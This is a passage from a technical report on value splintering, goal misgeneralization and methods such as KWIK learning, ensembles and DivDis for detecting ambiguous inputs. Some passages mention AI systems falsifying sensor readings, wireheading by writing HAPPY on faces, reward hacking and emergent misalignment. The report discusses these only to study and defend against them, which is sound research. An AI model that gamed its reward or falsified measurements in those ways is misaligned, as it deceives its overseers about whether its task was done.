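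The classifier then gets a picture of a white cat and labels it a dog. The picture is outside its training distribution, but F and Q have not changed. The commenter therefore suggested that splintering, unlike distribution shift, is caused by the system's own learning. The earlier example of clicks and smiles is the reverse of this one, since there the model changed and the data stayed the same.

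The commenter added that F never changes in most machine learning systems, including most neural networks, because learning changes only the parameters that represent Q. One can also describe any system as having fixed features by counting every change as a change in Q, so whether its features have changed depends partly on the description.

Armstrong asked why the distinction mattered, since insights about one situation may apply to the other. The commenter replied that it matters for prevention. Designers might prevent failures from a shift by improving the system's surroundings or helping it detect that it has left its training distribution. They might prevent failures from a change of model by altering the learning system to make dangerous changes less likely. The commenter agreed that once something has gone wrong, the options are much the same, such as switching the system off. Armstrong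 was more interested in what an agent could do for itself without being switched off.

The formalism can accommodate the white cat, because the set of environments E is part of the model. A model of the training pictures covers only black cats and white dogs. A model that also covers white cats is a refinement, in which the label could follow either colour or shape. But only an observer has this second model, not the classifier. Armstrong's reply therefore seems right about what to do with an ambiguity once a system has found it, but the commenter's distinction matters for finding it. A system that never revises its model can't discover a splintering by comparing its old model with its new one.

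The commenter also proposed preventing rewards from splintering by defining them only on features that every later model will keep. In practice, these would be sensor readings and commands to the system's own motors. De Blanc had already rejected a similar solution, which would not stop an AI from falsifying the readings.

### From a repainted car to new physics

Armstrong described a continuum on AXRP. At one end, a repainted car is obviously still a car, so there is a single trivial extrapolation. At the other end, the ontology changes so much that it may be unclear what to do.

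However, the size of a change is a poor guide to how ambiguous it is. Relativity was an enormous change, yet Armstrong sees a definite continuity between the old concept of energy and the new one. By contrast, he thinks "temperature" has two direct descendants, the physicist's quantity (the derivative of energy with respect to entropy) and how hot or cold something feels. A red furred cube differs only slightly from an ordinary rube, but it still leaves the sorter without a clear answer.

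Rohin Shah, summarising the 2020 post for the Alignment Newsletter, described splintering as replacing a coarse model with a finer one, where each coarse state corresponds to many finer states. For example, "one litre of gas at standard temperature and pressure" could be a litre of nitrogen, a litre of oxygen and so on. Similarly, "honour" has split into several more specific ideas, and it is unclear how a reward for honour should apply to them.

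This explains why features multiply, but not why a reward becomes ambiguous. A refactoring must give the same reward to all the finer states that correspond to one coarse state, so dividing gases into nitrogen and oxygen doesn't make a reward for temperature ambiguous. The ambiguity comes from states with no coarse counterpart. If honourable people in the old model always had both a good reputation and a strict code of conduct, the ambiguous case is someone with only one of them.

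### Seven cases

The table applies the definitions to seven cases.

| Case | Distribution shift | Value splintering | Goal misgeneralization | Ontological crisis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The belt carries nine ordinary rubes per blegg instead of equal numbers | Yes | No | No | No |
| A sorter's model expands to include red furred cubes before any arrive | No | Yes | No | No |
| An agent keeps collecting shields after the monsters are gone | Yes | No | Yes | No |
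| De Blanc's agent learns that its corridor has five locations | No | No | No | Yes |
| The CoinRun agent runs past the coin | Yes | In an observer's model | Yes | No |
| The classifier labels a white cat as a dog | Yes | In an observer's model | By Shah and colleagues' broader definition | No |
| An AI with a reward for elemental fire learns modern chemistry | No | Yes | No | Yes |

The shields come from a grid game that Shah and colleagues designed. An agent gains a point for each apple and loses one whenever a monster catches it, unless it has a shield, which destroys the monster instead. They trained one agent on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were almost always present, and tested it on 200-step episodes. In the longer episodes, it often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. An agent trained on 100-step episodes, which included periods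 without monsters, behaved almost exactly like one trained on 200-step episodes.

Goal misgeneralization occurs here without value splintering, because the training rewards were not ambiguous. The agent received points for apples and never for shields. It learned to favour shields anyway because that worked well while there were monsters. "Collect shields" would not be among the rewards that fit the training data, so extrapolating the reward correctly would not be enough. The agent would also have to practise with that reward in a world without monsters. Like every case of goal misgeneralization, this one involves a distribution shift, because the formal definition compares training with new environments.

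Another experiment by Langosco and colleagues shows splintering, but whether it also shows goal misgeneralization depends on the intended goal. They trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It went for the gem 89% of the time. They call this goal misgeneralization only if the agent was meant to collect lines. We can see that the training data fit two goals without knowing which was intended, but we can't say the agent learned the wrong goal until we know.

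### The terms applied to language models

Shah and colleagues also found goal misgeneralization without any reinforcement learning, in the 280-billion-parameter language model Gopher. Their prompt contained ten examples in which the model had to ask for the values of exactly two unknown variables to evaluate an expression. Given "6 + 2", which has no unknowns, Gopher tended to ask for the value of 6 before answering. It behaved as if its goal were to ask at least one question first.

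InstructGPT is a less certain example of goal misgeneralization. The model was trained on human ratings to be helpful, truthful and harmless, yet it gave detailed advice on shoplifting. It may have learned to be informative from harmless questions and carried this over to harmful ones. But its developers had told the raters to put helpfulness first, so the raters may have preferred such answers during training. In that case, the feedback itself was wrong, and this was not goal misgeneralization.

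Papers from 2026 apply the term "goal misgeneralization" to language models but do not always distinguish it from related terms. *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) describes a close equivalent of CoinRun, in which the correct answer to every training question is option A and the model learns to choose that position. The title calls this reward hacking, which means exploiting a flawed reward. But A was the correct answer in training, so "goal misgeneralization", which the paper also uses, fits better.

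*Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) defines goal misgeneralization in the usual way, as pursuing the intended objective in training and a different one in deployment. It discusses this together with specification gaming, and its example of feedback that rewards the appearance of correctness is a case of specification gaming. It also warns that a small difference between the intended and learned objectives can affect many later actions before anyone detects it. Scoring a model's intermediate steps helps with mistakes that can be checked locally, but the paper finds no evidence that such scoring reveals an agent pursuing the wrong objective over a long task.

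*Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) groups goal misgeneralization with emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a language model on narrow data, such as harmful advice on one subject, makes it misaligned much more broadly. Emergent misalignment fits the formal definition of goal misgeneralization poorly, because the training examples already contain behaviour that nobody would want from a deployed model. Splintering describes it better, because the examples fit both a narrow rule (give harmful advice on one subject) and a broad one (be harmful in general), and the model's behaviour elsewhere follows the broad one.

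## Detecting ambiguity rather than novelty

Before an AI can ask about a red furred cube or set it aside, it has to detect that the cube is a problem. In splintering, the problem is ambiguity, meaning that the candidate extrapolations disagree about the input. A common approach instead measures novelty, by checking whether the input is unlike the training data. A comment on Armstrong's 2020 post compared novelty to feeling surprised and ambiguity to feeling torn. Someone who sees a car painted in zebra stripes may be surprised, but will have no doubt that it is a car.

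### Four combinations

An input can be novel, ambiguous, both or neither.

| | Candidates agree | Candidates disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Like the training data | An ordinary rube | An ordinary-looking blegg that contains palladium, once the sorter knows about the metals |
| Unlike the training data | A repainted car | The first heart transplant patient, for doctors who define death as the stopping of the heart |

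The red furred cube is harder to classify as novel or familiar because each of its features appeared in training. If half the training objects were rubes, then half were red, half were cubes and half had fur. A detector that checks each feature separately would rate the cube as normal as any rube, although its label is undecided. One that checks combinations of features would flag it, because no red object in training had fur.

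With only four features, the second kind of detector would be ideal, since all fourteen unseen kinds of object have some features of a rube and some of a blegg. It fails once the objects also have irrelevant features. Suppose each object has twenty independent yes-or-no details, such as scratches and smudges. These allow over a million combinations, and ten thousand training objects can cover less than 1% of them, so nearly every ordinary rube would count as new. To avoid this, the detector would have to ignore the irrelevant features, but the training data don't determine which those are.

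### How novelty detectors work

A novelty detector gives each input a novelty score and flags those that pass a threshold. Researchers usually grade detectors by AUROC, the probability that a random new input gets a higher score than a random familiar one. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) examines the common types of detector and argues that none of them really measures whether an input comes from a different distribution.

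Some detectors estimate density, which is how likely an input is under a model of the training data. Li and colleagues give an example in which familiar inputs follow a bell curve centred on 0 and new ones follow a bell curve centred on 2. The most accurate model of the familiar inputs is centred on 0, so it flags points far from 0 on either side, even though nearly all the new inputs are on the right. Its AUROC is about 0.86. A model centred far to the left fits the familiar inputs very poorly, but its AUROC is about 0.92 because it correctly ranks points further right as more likely to be new.

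Other detectors use an image classifier's internal features, the list of numbers it computes from each picture before choosing a label. They measure how far a new picture's list is from those of the training classes, so they can only pick up differences that the classifier learned to represent. Li and colleagues trained a classifier on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then tested it on dogs. Its training had not required it to tell dogs from cats, and the distance method had an AUROC of 0.537. In the same way, a sorter that learned only colour would place the red furred cube among the rubes.

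The simplest detectors use the classifier's confidence, the highest probability it gives to any label. When the threshold was set to accept 95% of familiar images, confidence-based detectors missed over 60% of new ones on average. Many photographs in ImageNet, a standard image collection, show several objects and have more than one correct label. Classifiers are often unsure about these photographs, so the detectors also raised false alarms on them. Confidence-based scores barely separated them from images of new kinds of object, with an AUROC of about 0.6.

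These false alarms do detect ambiguity in a sense, since a photograph with two correct labels is ambiguous. But a single classifier's confidence depends only on the rule it happened to learn, so it can miss ambiguity about which rule is right. A sorter that uses colour will have high confidence about the furred cube, because the cube is as red as any rube.

Training a classifier to be more cautious about novelty can make it worse at recognising the repainted car. Li and colleagues trained one to be unsure about a large set of outside images. It became better at detecting most new kinds of object, but its accuracy on altered versions of familiar images fell by over 10%.

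Novelty is hard even to define for language models. *Specification-Aware Predictive Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) uses image classifiers to test whether its measure detects new inputs, because the training sets of modern language models are vast and often secret.

### Knowing what it knows

The alternative is to keep all hypotheses that fit the data and flag the inputs on which they disagree. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) traces this idea to 1982 work on version spaces and to query-by-committee, a method from 1992. A version space is the set of hypotheses that fit the data. In query-by-committee, a learner requests labels for inputs on which its hypotheses disagree.

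Li, Littman and Walsh (2008), in *Knows What It Knows*, turned detection by disagreement into a formal guarantee, known as KWIK learning. At each step the learner receives an input and either predicts the output or answers "I don't know", in which case it observes the correct output. A KWIK algorithm has to meet two conditions, where ε is the error allowed in a prediction and δ is the allowed chance of failure:

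- With probability at least 1 − δ, every prediction it makes is within ε of the truth.
- It answers "I don't know" at most B(ε, δ) times, however long it runs.

If there are finitely many hypotheses and the observations contain no errors, a simple algorithm meets both conditions. It makes a prediction only when all the remaining hypotheses agree. Otherwise it answers "I don't know" and then discards the hypotheses that turn out to be wrong. Each time, it discards at least one hypothesis and never the true one, so if it starts with |H| hypotheses, it answers "I don't know" at most |H| − 1 times.

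Li, Littman and Walsh describe a bar where one patron starts fights and another prevents them, and a learner must predict whether a group of patrons will fight. With ten patrons, there are 90 possible pairs of troublemaker and peacemaker, so the learner answers "I don't know" at most 89 times, even though the patrons can form 1,024 groups.

Another of their examples shows that ambiguity and novelty can occur separately. The learner has to predict the distance from each input point to a hidden point on a plane. It knows that (−4, 0) and (4, 0) are both 5 units from the hidden point, so that point must be at (0, 3) or (0, −3). An input at (1000, 0) is far from anything in the data, but it is equally far from both candidates, so the learner can predict the distance. An input at (4, 1) is close to a known point, but it is about 4.5 units from one candidate and 5.7 from the other, so the learner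 can't tell which distance is correct.

The KWIK guarantee covers any sequence of inputs, including one chosen by an adversary or produced by the learner's own actions. Many other guarantees hold only if the inputs during use resemble those in training, so they would not help with an AI that could start making furred cubes itself.

This caution can make a learner say "I don't know" very often. Suppose the concept is a list of yes-or-no conditions that must all hold, chosen from n possible ones. A learner that is allowed to make mistakes can learn the concept with at most n + 1 of them, while a KWIK learner may have to answer "I don't know" on the order of 2^(n/2) times. For n = 40, that is at most 41 mistakes compared with roughly a million "I don't know" answers.

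The guarantee also assumes that one of the learner's initial hypotheses is true. If none is, the limit on questions still holds, but the predictions can be wrong. For example, a sorter might have four hypotheses, one for each visible feature, in a factory that wants everything containing palladium in the rube bin. All four hypotheses put an ordinary-looking blegg with palladium in the blegg bin, so the sorter confidently puts it there without asking. Since it sees the correct answer only when it asks, it may never discover that all its hypotheses are wrong.

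The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on risks from advanced AI, included a closely related problem in its machine-learning agenda, *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016). The problem, called inductive ambiguity identification, is to train systems to detect inputs whose classification is highly underdetermined by the training data and to notify people about them.

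Their main example is a well-known parable about a neural network trained to tell Soviet tanks from American ones. All the Soviet tanks were photographed on a sunny day and all the American tanks on a cloudy day, so the network learned to judge brightness. A KWIK learner with one hypothesis about tanks and another about brightness would request a label if shown an American tank in sunshine. They also mention a similar case from computer scientist Tom Dietterich's laboratory, where a classifier identified bugs by the size of the bubbles in their microscope slides.

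Taylor and colleagues regarded this as essentially the same technical challenge as making systems robust to changes in distribution, including by detecting novelty, but the hidden-point example suggests that the two are different. They also acknowledged that KWIK had efficient algorithms only for simple classes of hypotheses, and that a version that could cope when the true hypothesis is not in the class might need exponentially many labels even for linear hypotheses. *Online Selective Classification with Limited Feedback* (2021) handles that case by comparing the learner with competitors that may also abstain. This is more realistic, but it does not guarantee that every prediction will be right.

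### Why an ensemble can agree and be wrong

Nobody can list all the neural networks that fit a large data set, so the usual substitute is an ensemble, a group of networks trained on the same data from different random starting points. Disagreement within the ensemble serves as a proxy for disagreement among the hypotheses that fit the data. This works only if the networks learn different rules.

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) studied systems for images, language, medical scans and health records. Models that differed only in arbitrary choices, such as the random seed, did equally well on ordinary test data but behaved differently on stress tests.

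However, a different starting point doesn't change a network's preference for simple rules. Harshay Shah, Tamuly and colleagues tested this in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020), using artificial data where each example was a list of fifty numbers. One number could separate the two classes with a single cut, but it was uninformative for half the examples, so a network that relied on it could get only 75% right. Each of the other numbers separated the classes perfectly but required several cuts.

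Every network used the simple number and made mistakes on the same examples, so ensembles of three, five and ten networks all stayed at 75% accuracy. On data where all the numbers were equally simple, the networks used different ones, and ensembles of five and ten were about 15% and 20% more accurate than a single network. An ensemble can therefore reveal a choice between equally simple rules, but it may miss the intended rule if a simpler one is available.

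Shah, Tamuly and colleagues found the same bias in image classifiers. Each training picture had a handwritten digit above a photograph, with zeros always above cars and ones always above trucks. Four types of network reached 100% accuracy using only the digits, and scrambling the photographs made no difference to their predictions. Yet a network trained on the photographs alone got 95.4% right. A zero above a truck is this data set's equivalent of the red furred cube, and the networks in an ensemble would all confidently give it the same label.

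Collecting more data of the same kind doesn't necessarily help. Li, Lu and colleagues tested a classifier that tracks uncertainty about its own parameters. As they trained it on more pictures of aeroplanes, dogs and trucks, its uncertainty shrank and it became worse at detecting new inputs. Researchers have therefore developed training methods that force networks to disagree. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) describes one such attempt, which overcame the bias on the digits and photographs but was ineffective on harder tasks.

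### Measuring the two separately

Researchers usually divide a model's uncertainty into two kinds. Aleatoric uncertainty would remain even with unlimited data, as with a smudged digit that could be a 1 or a 7. Epistemic uncertainty is about which model is correct. For an ensemble, a standard formula separates them:

entropy of the average prediction = average entropy of the members' predictions + mutual information.

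The average entropy represents aleatoric uncertainty, and the mutual information represents epistemic uncertainty. If half the members are certain that the cube is a rube and half are certain that it is a blegg, the average prediction is 50–50. Its entropy is one bit, all of it mutual information. If every member predicts 50–50, the average prediction's entropy is also one bit, but the mutual information is zero.

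By this division, splintering is epistemic. But researchers also use epistemic uncertainty to detect novelty, so the standard terms do not separate ambiguity from novelty. *Trust Me, I Know the Way* (Wimmer, Bischl and Bothmann, 2025) compares two people's beliefs about a coin. One thinks every degree of bias is equally likely, while the other is sure that the coin always lands the same way up but doesn't know which way. The mutual information is about 0.28 bits for the first person and 1 bit for the second, who is torn between two possibilities.

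Their experiment suggests that the same difference occurs in trained networks. They trained ensembles of three networks to sort handwritten digits into three groups (1–3, 4–6 and 7–9), then tested them on zeros, which belong to no group. Among the least confident fifth of predictions, networks trained on plain digits fully disagreed about only a few zeros, but disagreement was close to the maximum when at least 95% of the training images were coloured according to their group. Zeros were new to the networks in both cases, so novelty alone can't explain the difference.

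Wimmer and colleagues warn that an ensemble could also agree on a shortcut. When a single coloured pixel marked the group in every training image, the networks began to agree again later in training.

Other work tests whether two separate scores can distinguish ambiguous inputs from new ones. *Uncertainty-Preserving QBNNs* (2025) uses Dirty-MNIST, a standard test set that combines ordinary handwritten digits with digits that resemble two numbers at once. It uses pictures of clothing as the unfamiliar inputs. The aleatoric score should pick out the ambiguous digits, and the epistemic score the clothes.

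*Interpretable Uncertainty Routing Separating Emotion Ambiguity from Distribution Shift* (2026) applies the idea to photographs of facial expressions, deferring on ambiguous faces and rejecting unfamiliar images. It uses two scores to separate them, because a single threshold would put both kinds on the same side. But the scores overlapped considerably. The aleatoric score had a rank correlation of 0.657 with human disagreement about the expression, and the epistemic score had one of 0.586.

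Findings also conflict on which score better detects novelty. *Position* (2026) cites a benchmark in which aleatoric scores outperformed epistemic ones. *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* (2025) found that mutual information was the most reliable of the epistemic measures it compared, although this could depend on the type of shift.

The ambiguity in these tests differs from splintering because it appears in the training labels, where people disagree about a puzzling face. Nobody disagreed about the ordinary rubes and bleggs, so nothing in their labels indicated that the furred cube would be hard to classify.

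Reward models, which learn from human judgements to score a system's behaviour, have the same problem. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues that a reward model trained on pooled judgements cannot tell unanimous agreement from an even split. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) separately measures disagreement within an ensemble and among human raters for each action. It treats the raters' disagreement as a sign that the objective is ambiguous, and assumes that uncertainty puts an upper limit on the reward's error.

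The AI that falsifies carbon dioxide readings could violate this assumption. If the raters saw only the readings, they would all approve, and networks trained on their ratings would probably predict approval.

*Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) trained ten reward models on the same data and found that they gave different scores to the same answers in tests of chat, safety and reasoning. The ten scoring components of the final ensemble had only 20,480 trainable parameters in total, so the models probably share most of their internal features. If so, their disagreement could not reveal an ambiguity that depends on a feature none of them represents.

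Work on ambiguous questions is closer to detecting splintering. *From Answers to Interpretations* (2026) tests whether methods for language models can detect questions with several valid interpretations. Its three data sets cover factual questions, questions about images and requests to a database. A question counts as ambiguous if different clarifications lead to different valid answers, regardless of how unusual the question is. But the data sets contain only ambiguities that people had already noticed, whereas a splintering detector should also find ones that nobody has thought of.

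### Armstrong's test for reward splintering

Armstrong's test measures how much the disagreement between candidate rewards matters for what the AI might do. Each candidate r gets a weight

f(r) = exp(−d(r) − c(r)),

where d(r) is how far r departs from the rewards in the training data and c(r) is how complex it is. A candidate that fits almost perfectly therefore keeps some weight, which gives the definition of splintering some of the tolerance for error it lacked. Let m(r) be the highest expected value of r that the AI could achieve. The amount of splintering is

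Σ f(r) m(r) − m(Σ f(r) r).

The first term maximises each candidate separately and adds up the weighted results. The second is the best that a single policy can do on the weighted mixture. The difference is zero if one policy is best for every candidate, and positive otherwise. If the difference passes a threshold, the AI concludes that its reward has splintered.

Suppose counting red things and counting smooth things each have a weight of ½. If the AI can only make ten ordinary rubes, both terms are 10 and the difference is zero. If it can instead make either twenty red furred cubes or twenty smooth blue eggs, each count could reach 20 separately, but no single plan scores more than 10 on the mixture, so the difference is 10.

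Unlike the length L(r) from Armstrong's generalised models, this test can detect the ambiguity even if furred cubes are extremely rare, as long as the AI could make them. However, the result depends on the scale of each reward, so a strange candidate with an enormous possible score could dominate it despite having a small weight.

The AI has to return to its training data and repeat the test each time it discovers a new feature. Suppose the sorter gets a metal detector long after training. It checks the original objects and finds palladium in nearly all the rubes and vanadium in nearly all the bleggs. Metal is now a candidate for the feature that defines the categories, so ordinary-looking bleggs that contain palladium become ambiguous. A novelty detector based on appearance would not flag these objects, and some of them may have been in the training data.

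The sorter can make this check only if it can still measure the new feature on its training examples. If it kept only photographs of the objects, it would have to examine new rubes and bleggs and assume the old ones were similar.

### What a detector cannot promise

The training data can never exclude a rule that makes an exception for one unseen input. So when a detector's hypotheses agree on an input, their agreement is reassuring only if we have some reason beyond that data to think the right rule is among them, or at least agrees with them on that input.

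Including every possible rule would not solve the problem. The 16,384 rules that fit the rube factory's training data split evenly on each of the fourteen unseen kinds of object. A KWIK learner that considered all of them would have to ask about every kind, and would learn nothing about the others from each answer. It would never make a mistake, but it would memorise the labels without learning a concept. Designers therefore have to choose a smaller set, using their judgement about what people might plausibly mean.

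Disagreement between hypotheses can be useful even when none of them is the right rule. *REALITrees* (2026) tested a learner whose hypotheses were decision trees, including in cases where no tree could represent the target exactly. The trees became "equally misspecified experts", but by asking about cases where they disagreed, the learner still reached the most plausible wrong answer faster than a standard ensemble did. This improves accuracy, but the learner gets no warning when all the hypotheses make the same mistake, as they would with the rube in the display case.

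## Generating candidate extrapolations from unlabelled data

Diversification generates a short list of candidate extrapolations when nobody can list them all. It trains several predictors to agree on the labelled data but disagree on unlabelled data, which are further examples without answers.

### Why ordinary training gives one continuation

Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2021), in *Evading the Simplicity Bias*, tested neural networks' preference for simple rules with collages of a handwritten digit, a house number, an item of clothing and a small photograph. In the training data, any one of the four pictures was enough to predict the label. They trained 32 networks from different starting points, then tested each picture's influence by randomising the other three. All the networks used only the handwritten digit. The best network scored 99.7% when the digit predicted the label and about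 50%, chance level, when any other picture did.

The same type of network can learn to use the other pictures when it can't rely on the digit. When Teney and colleagues randomised everything in the training data except the picture being tested, it reached 89.7% accuracy on house numbers, 77.4% on clothing and 68.7% on photographs. In the original collages, a network that used the digit made almost no errors, so further training had little to correct.

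### How DivDis finds a second rule

In *Diversify and Disambiguate*, Lee, Yao and Finn (2022) proposed DivDis, which first trains several predictors and then selects one. The predictors share a network that turns each image into a list of features. Each predictor has its own final layer, called a head, that turns those features into a label. Because the predictors share everything except the head, adding another takes little extra computation.

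Training minimises a loss with three parts:

Σᵢ L(fᵢ) + λ₁ Σᵢ≠ⱼ I(fᵢ, fⱼ) + λ₂ Σᵢ D(fᵢ).

L(fᵢ) is head i's error on the labelled data, so every head has to fit the training examples. I(fᵢ, fⱼ) is the mutual information between two heads' predictions on the unlabelled data, which measures how much one head's answer reveals about the other's. D(fᵢ) is an optional term that grows when the proportion of each label in a head's predictions differs from what the designers expect. It stops a head from giving every unlabelled image the same label. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set how much the last two terms count.

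For two heads, the mutual information in bits is

I = Σ p(a, b) log₂ [p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b))],

where p(a, b) is the share of unlabelled images to which the first head gives label a and the second gives label b.

Suppose every labelled photograph shows either a smiling face with the word HAPPY written on it or an unsmiling face with the word SAD. There are four unlabelled photographs, one for each combination of expression and word. Head 1 has learned to classify by the word. Head 2 must correctly label the two combinations that occur in the labelled data, which leaves four possible rules for labelling the other two.

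| Head 2's rule | Smiling, HAPPY | Smiling, SAD | Unsmiling, HAPPY | Unsmiling, SAD | Penalty (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text, like head 1 | happy | sad | happy | sad | 1 |
| Happy if either feature is | happy | happy | happy | sad | 0.31 |
| Happy only if both are | happy | sad | sad | sad | 0.31 |
| Expression | happy | happy | sad | sad | 0 |

If head 2 copies head 1, both output "happy" for half the faces and "sad" for the other half, so the penalty is 2 × ½ log₂(½ / ¼) = 1 bit. If head 2 uses the expression, each of the four pairs of outputs occurs once, so every p(a, b) is ¼, the same as p(a) p(b), and the penalty is zero.

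Rewarding the heads for disagreeing as often as possible would be simpler, but a head that always gave the opposite of head 1's answer would disagree on every input while still relying on the text. The mutual information penalty for this head is 1 bit, the same as for a head that copies head 1.

After training, DivDis ranks the unlabelled images by how much the heads differ on them, obtains labels for the top few, and keeps the head that gets the most right. In the example, a label for the smiling face marked SAD would be enough. One label was also enough in Lee and colleagues' test on the earlier data set of digits above photographs. A person could also choose between the heads without labelling anything new, by looking at which part of an image each head uses. On an ordinary training image, both heads gave the same label, but one relied on the digit and the other on the photograph.

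### Results when the correlation is complete

Waterbirds is a standard test set made by pasting pictures of land birds and water birds onto land and water backgrounds. Lee and colleagues removed every mismatched image from the training data, so the background predicted the type of bird perfectly. They did the same for two tasks with celebrity photographs and for MultiNLI, a set of sentence pairs in which words such as "never" tend to accompany contradictions. The table gives accuracy on the combination of features that each method handled worst.

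| Task | Ordinary training | Better of two earlier methods | DivDis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 7.0% | 47.1% | 82.4% |
| Celebrities: open mouth, with lipstick as the spurious feature | 57.0% | 59.3% | 85.6% |
| Celebrities: attractiveness, with smiling as the spurious feature | 41.1% | 61.3% | 68.5% |
| MultiNLI | 22.8% | 40.5% | 71.5% |

The comparison favours DivDis, because the earlier methods give more weight to training examples that break the correlation, and here there were none. The earlier methods also had no unlabelled data. An ordinary ensemble of two networks, given the same help with selection, is a better comparison. It scored only 36.0% on Waterbirds, so most of DivDis's advantage came from how it trained the heads. DivDis with four labelled images from the new distribution also did better than two fine-tuning methods that used 128.

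The gain was much smaller in the chest drain example from the beginning of this report, where the correlation arose in real hospital data. On patients without a drain, the AUROC for detecting a collapsed lung rose from 0.717 to 0.737.

### Which features come apart

On AXRP, Armstrong explained the role of unlabelled data with double MNIST, a set of images in which one handwritten digit sits above another. The training images show either two zeros, labelled "zero", or two ones, labelled "one". People see two features, the top digit and the bottom digit, but a classifier could also use the upper left curve of a zero or any other piece of either digit. These very simple images contain hundreds of usable features, and each could give a different continuation of the concept.

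Which candidates are useful depends on the unlabelled images. If many of these show a zero above a one or a one above a zero, the two digits vary separately but the parts of each digit still occur together, so the useful candidates are "top digit" and "bottom digit". If the unlabelled images instead contain digits whose left and right halves don't match, other features vary separately and the useful candidates are different.

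Lee and colleagues' formal definition has the same effect, because it treats two rules as equivalent if they give the same answer on every unlabelled image. Suppose each digit has a hundred usable pieces, so there are 200 rules that each rely on one piece. On images of whole digits, the hundred rules for the top digit all agree, as do the hundred for the bottom digit, so only two distinct rules remain.

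Unlabelled data provide some of the information that training data lack. A learner doesn't have to decide in advance whether scratches, smudges or the curve of a zero matter. It considers them only when they lead to different answers about something it has seen. By contrast, a KWIK learner needs its full list of hypotheses at the start.

### A method that uses only the labelled data

Teney and colleagues make predictors differ without unlabelled data, by comparing their gradients on the training examples. A gradient describes how much a classifier's output would change if each part of its input changed slightly. For two classifiers g₁ and g₂ and a training example h, the penalty is

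δ = ∇g₁(h) · ∇g₂(h),

and training adds this up over all examples and all pairs of classifiers.

If a rube sorter's score depends only on redness, its gradient with respect to redness and smoothness is (1, 0). A sorter that depends only on smoothness has the gradient (0, 1), so the penalty for the pair is zero. Two colour sorters have a penalty of 1, and a colour sorter paired with one that gives each feature a weight of ½ has a penalty of ½. The sorters can still agree on ordinary rubes, but their predictions diverge as objects become less like the training examples.

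On the four-picture collages, the best of 96 such models for each kind of picture scored 84.7% on house numbers, 71.7% on clothing and 61.7% on photographs. With eight models, the best scores were 82.1%, 59.6% and 55.8%. DivDis with four heads scored 75.1%, 66.1% and 53.4%, the last of these barely above chance.

Lee and colleagues found that the gradient method depended heavily on image size. When they doubled the collages' resolution, its score fell to about chance on everything except the handwritten digits, while DivDis scored about the same as before. On Waterbirds with complete correlation, the gradient method scored 33.4%, no better than an ordinary ensemble. However, they used their own implementation and only two models, and Teney and colleagues had found that larger collections of models usually work better.

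The gradient method trains classifiers to differ in every direction the labelled data allow, even if the inputs seen in use never vary in that direction. This may be why it needs so many models. DivDis needs fewer because the unlabelled images restrict the search.

### The HappyFaces benchmark

Aligned AI released HappyFaces in 2022 to measure how well an algorithm can generate both candidates from ambiguous data. It uses the faces and words from the four-image example. Armstrong described it on AXRP as a toy model of wireheading, which means maximising the measurement of success instead of success itself. An AI rewarded for happy images might learn to get its reward by writing HAPPY on unsmiling faces.

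In the labelled set, smiling faces always have the word HAPPY and unsmiling faces always have the word SAD. The unlabelled set contains all four combinations, with nothing to indicate which combination each image has. The algorithm has to produce two classifiers, one for expressions and one for text. A validation set with equal numbers of each combination tests both, and Aligned AI withheld a similar test set.

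The mix rate is the share of unlabelled images in which the expression and the text conflict. A lower mix rate makes the task harder, because fewer images show that the features are separate. The benchmark has two measures:

- the lowest mix rate at which both classifiers label more than 90% of the test images correctly;
- the average performance over mix rates from 0% to 30%.

A score of 0.75 on this benchmark is poor. An algorithm that learned only the text and used it for both classifiers would score that much, by getting all the text and half the expressions right. Aligned AI's own methods scored 0.925 at a mix rate of 10% and averaged 0.903 over mix rates from 0% to 30%. The latter is about 60% of the way from 0.75 to a perfect score. Aligned AI had not yet published how its methods worked. Leask, Armstrong and Gorman, who used its technology to find ambiguities in other image data,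 also left the details for a later paper.

In the original version of Waterbirds, the correlation between bird type and background is strong but imperfect. Of the 4,795 training images, 240 (about 5%) show a bird on the "wrong" background, and these labelled exceptions indicate that the label refers to the bird. HappyFaces has no such exceptions, so "expression" and "text" fit the labels equally well and an algorithm has to find both. Lee and colleagues' filtered version of Waterbirds also has no exceptions, and its images are more natural.

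One reader objected that HappyFaces was really a test of clustering. An algorithm could sort the unlabelled images into four groups, use the labelled data to identify the two familiar ones, and build two classifiers that label the other two groups in opposite ways. This seems a fair description of the task, but the method relies on knowing that there are two features with two values each. The reader accepted that the method probably wouldn't win, since the initial clustering ignores the labels.

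Another reader asked how to stop people from cropping the images to separate the face from the text. Cropping would use a person's knowledge of the features, and the benchmark is supposed to be solved without it. Aligned AI replied that it intended HappyFaces as a toy model of detecting unexpected splintering in deployed systems. Engineers who know the subject would still build and monitor those systems.

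### How often the features disagree

DivDis works best when the features are statistically independent in the unlabelled data, which means a mix rate of 50% if both labels are equally common. Suppose there are twenty unlabelled faces and only two have conflicting text and expressions, a mix rate of 10%. The correct pair of heads, one for each feature, has a penalty of 0.53 bits. The heads could reduce it by also disagreeing about some of the other eighteen faces, but then at least one head would be wrong about each of those faces.

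D-BAT, a similar method from *Agree to Disagree* (2022), instead rewards the predictors for disagreeing about every unlabelled image. It trains them one after another and minimises the average of

−log [p₁(1 − p₂) + (1 − p₁)p₂],

where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities that two predictors give to the label "happy". The expression in brackets is the probability that they disagree. This suits a mix rate of 100%, when every unlabelled face has conflicting features.

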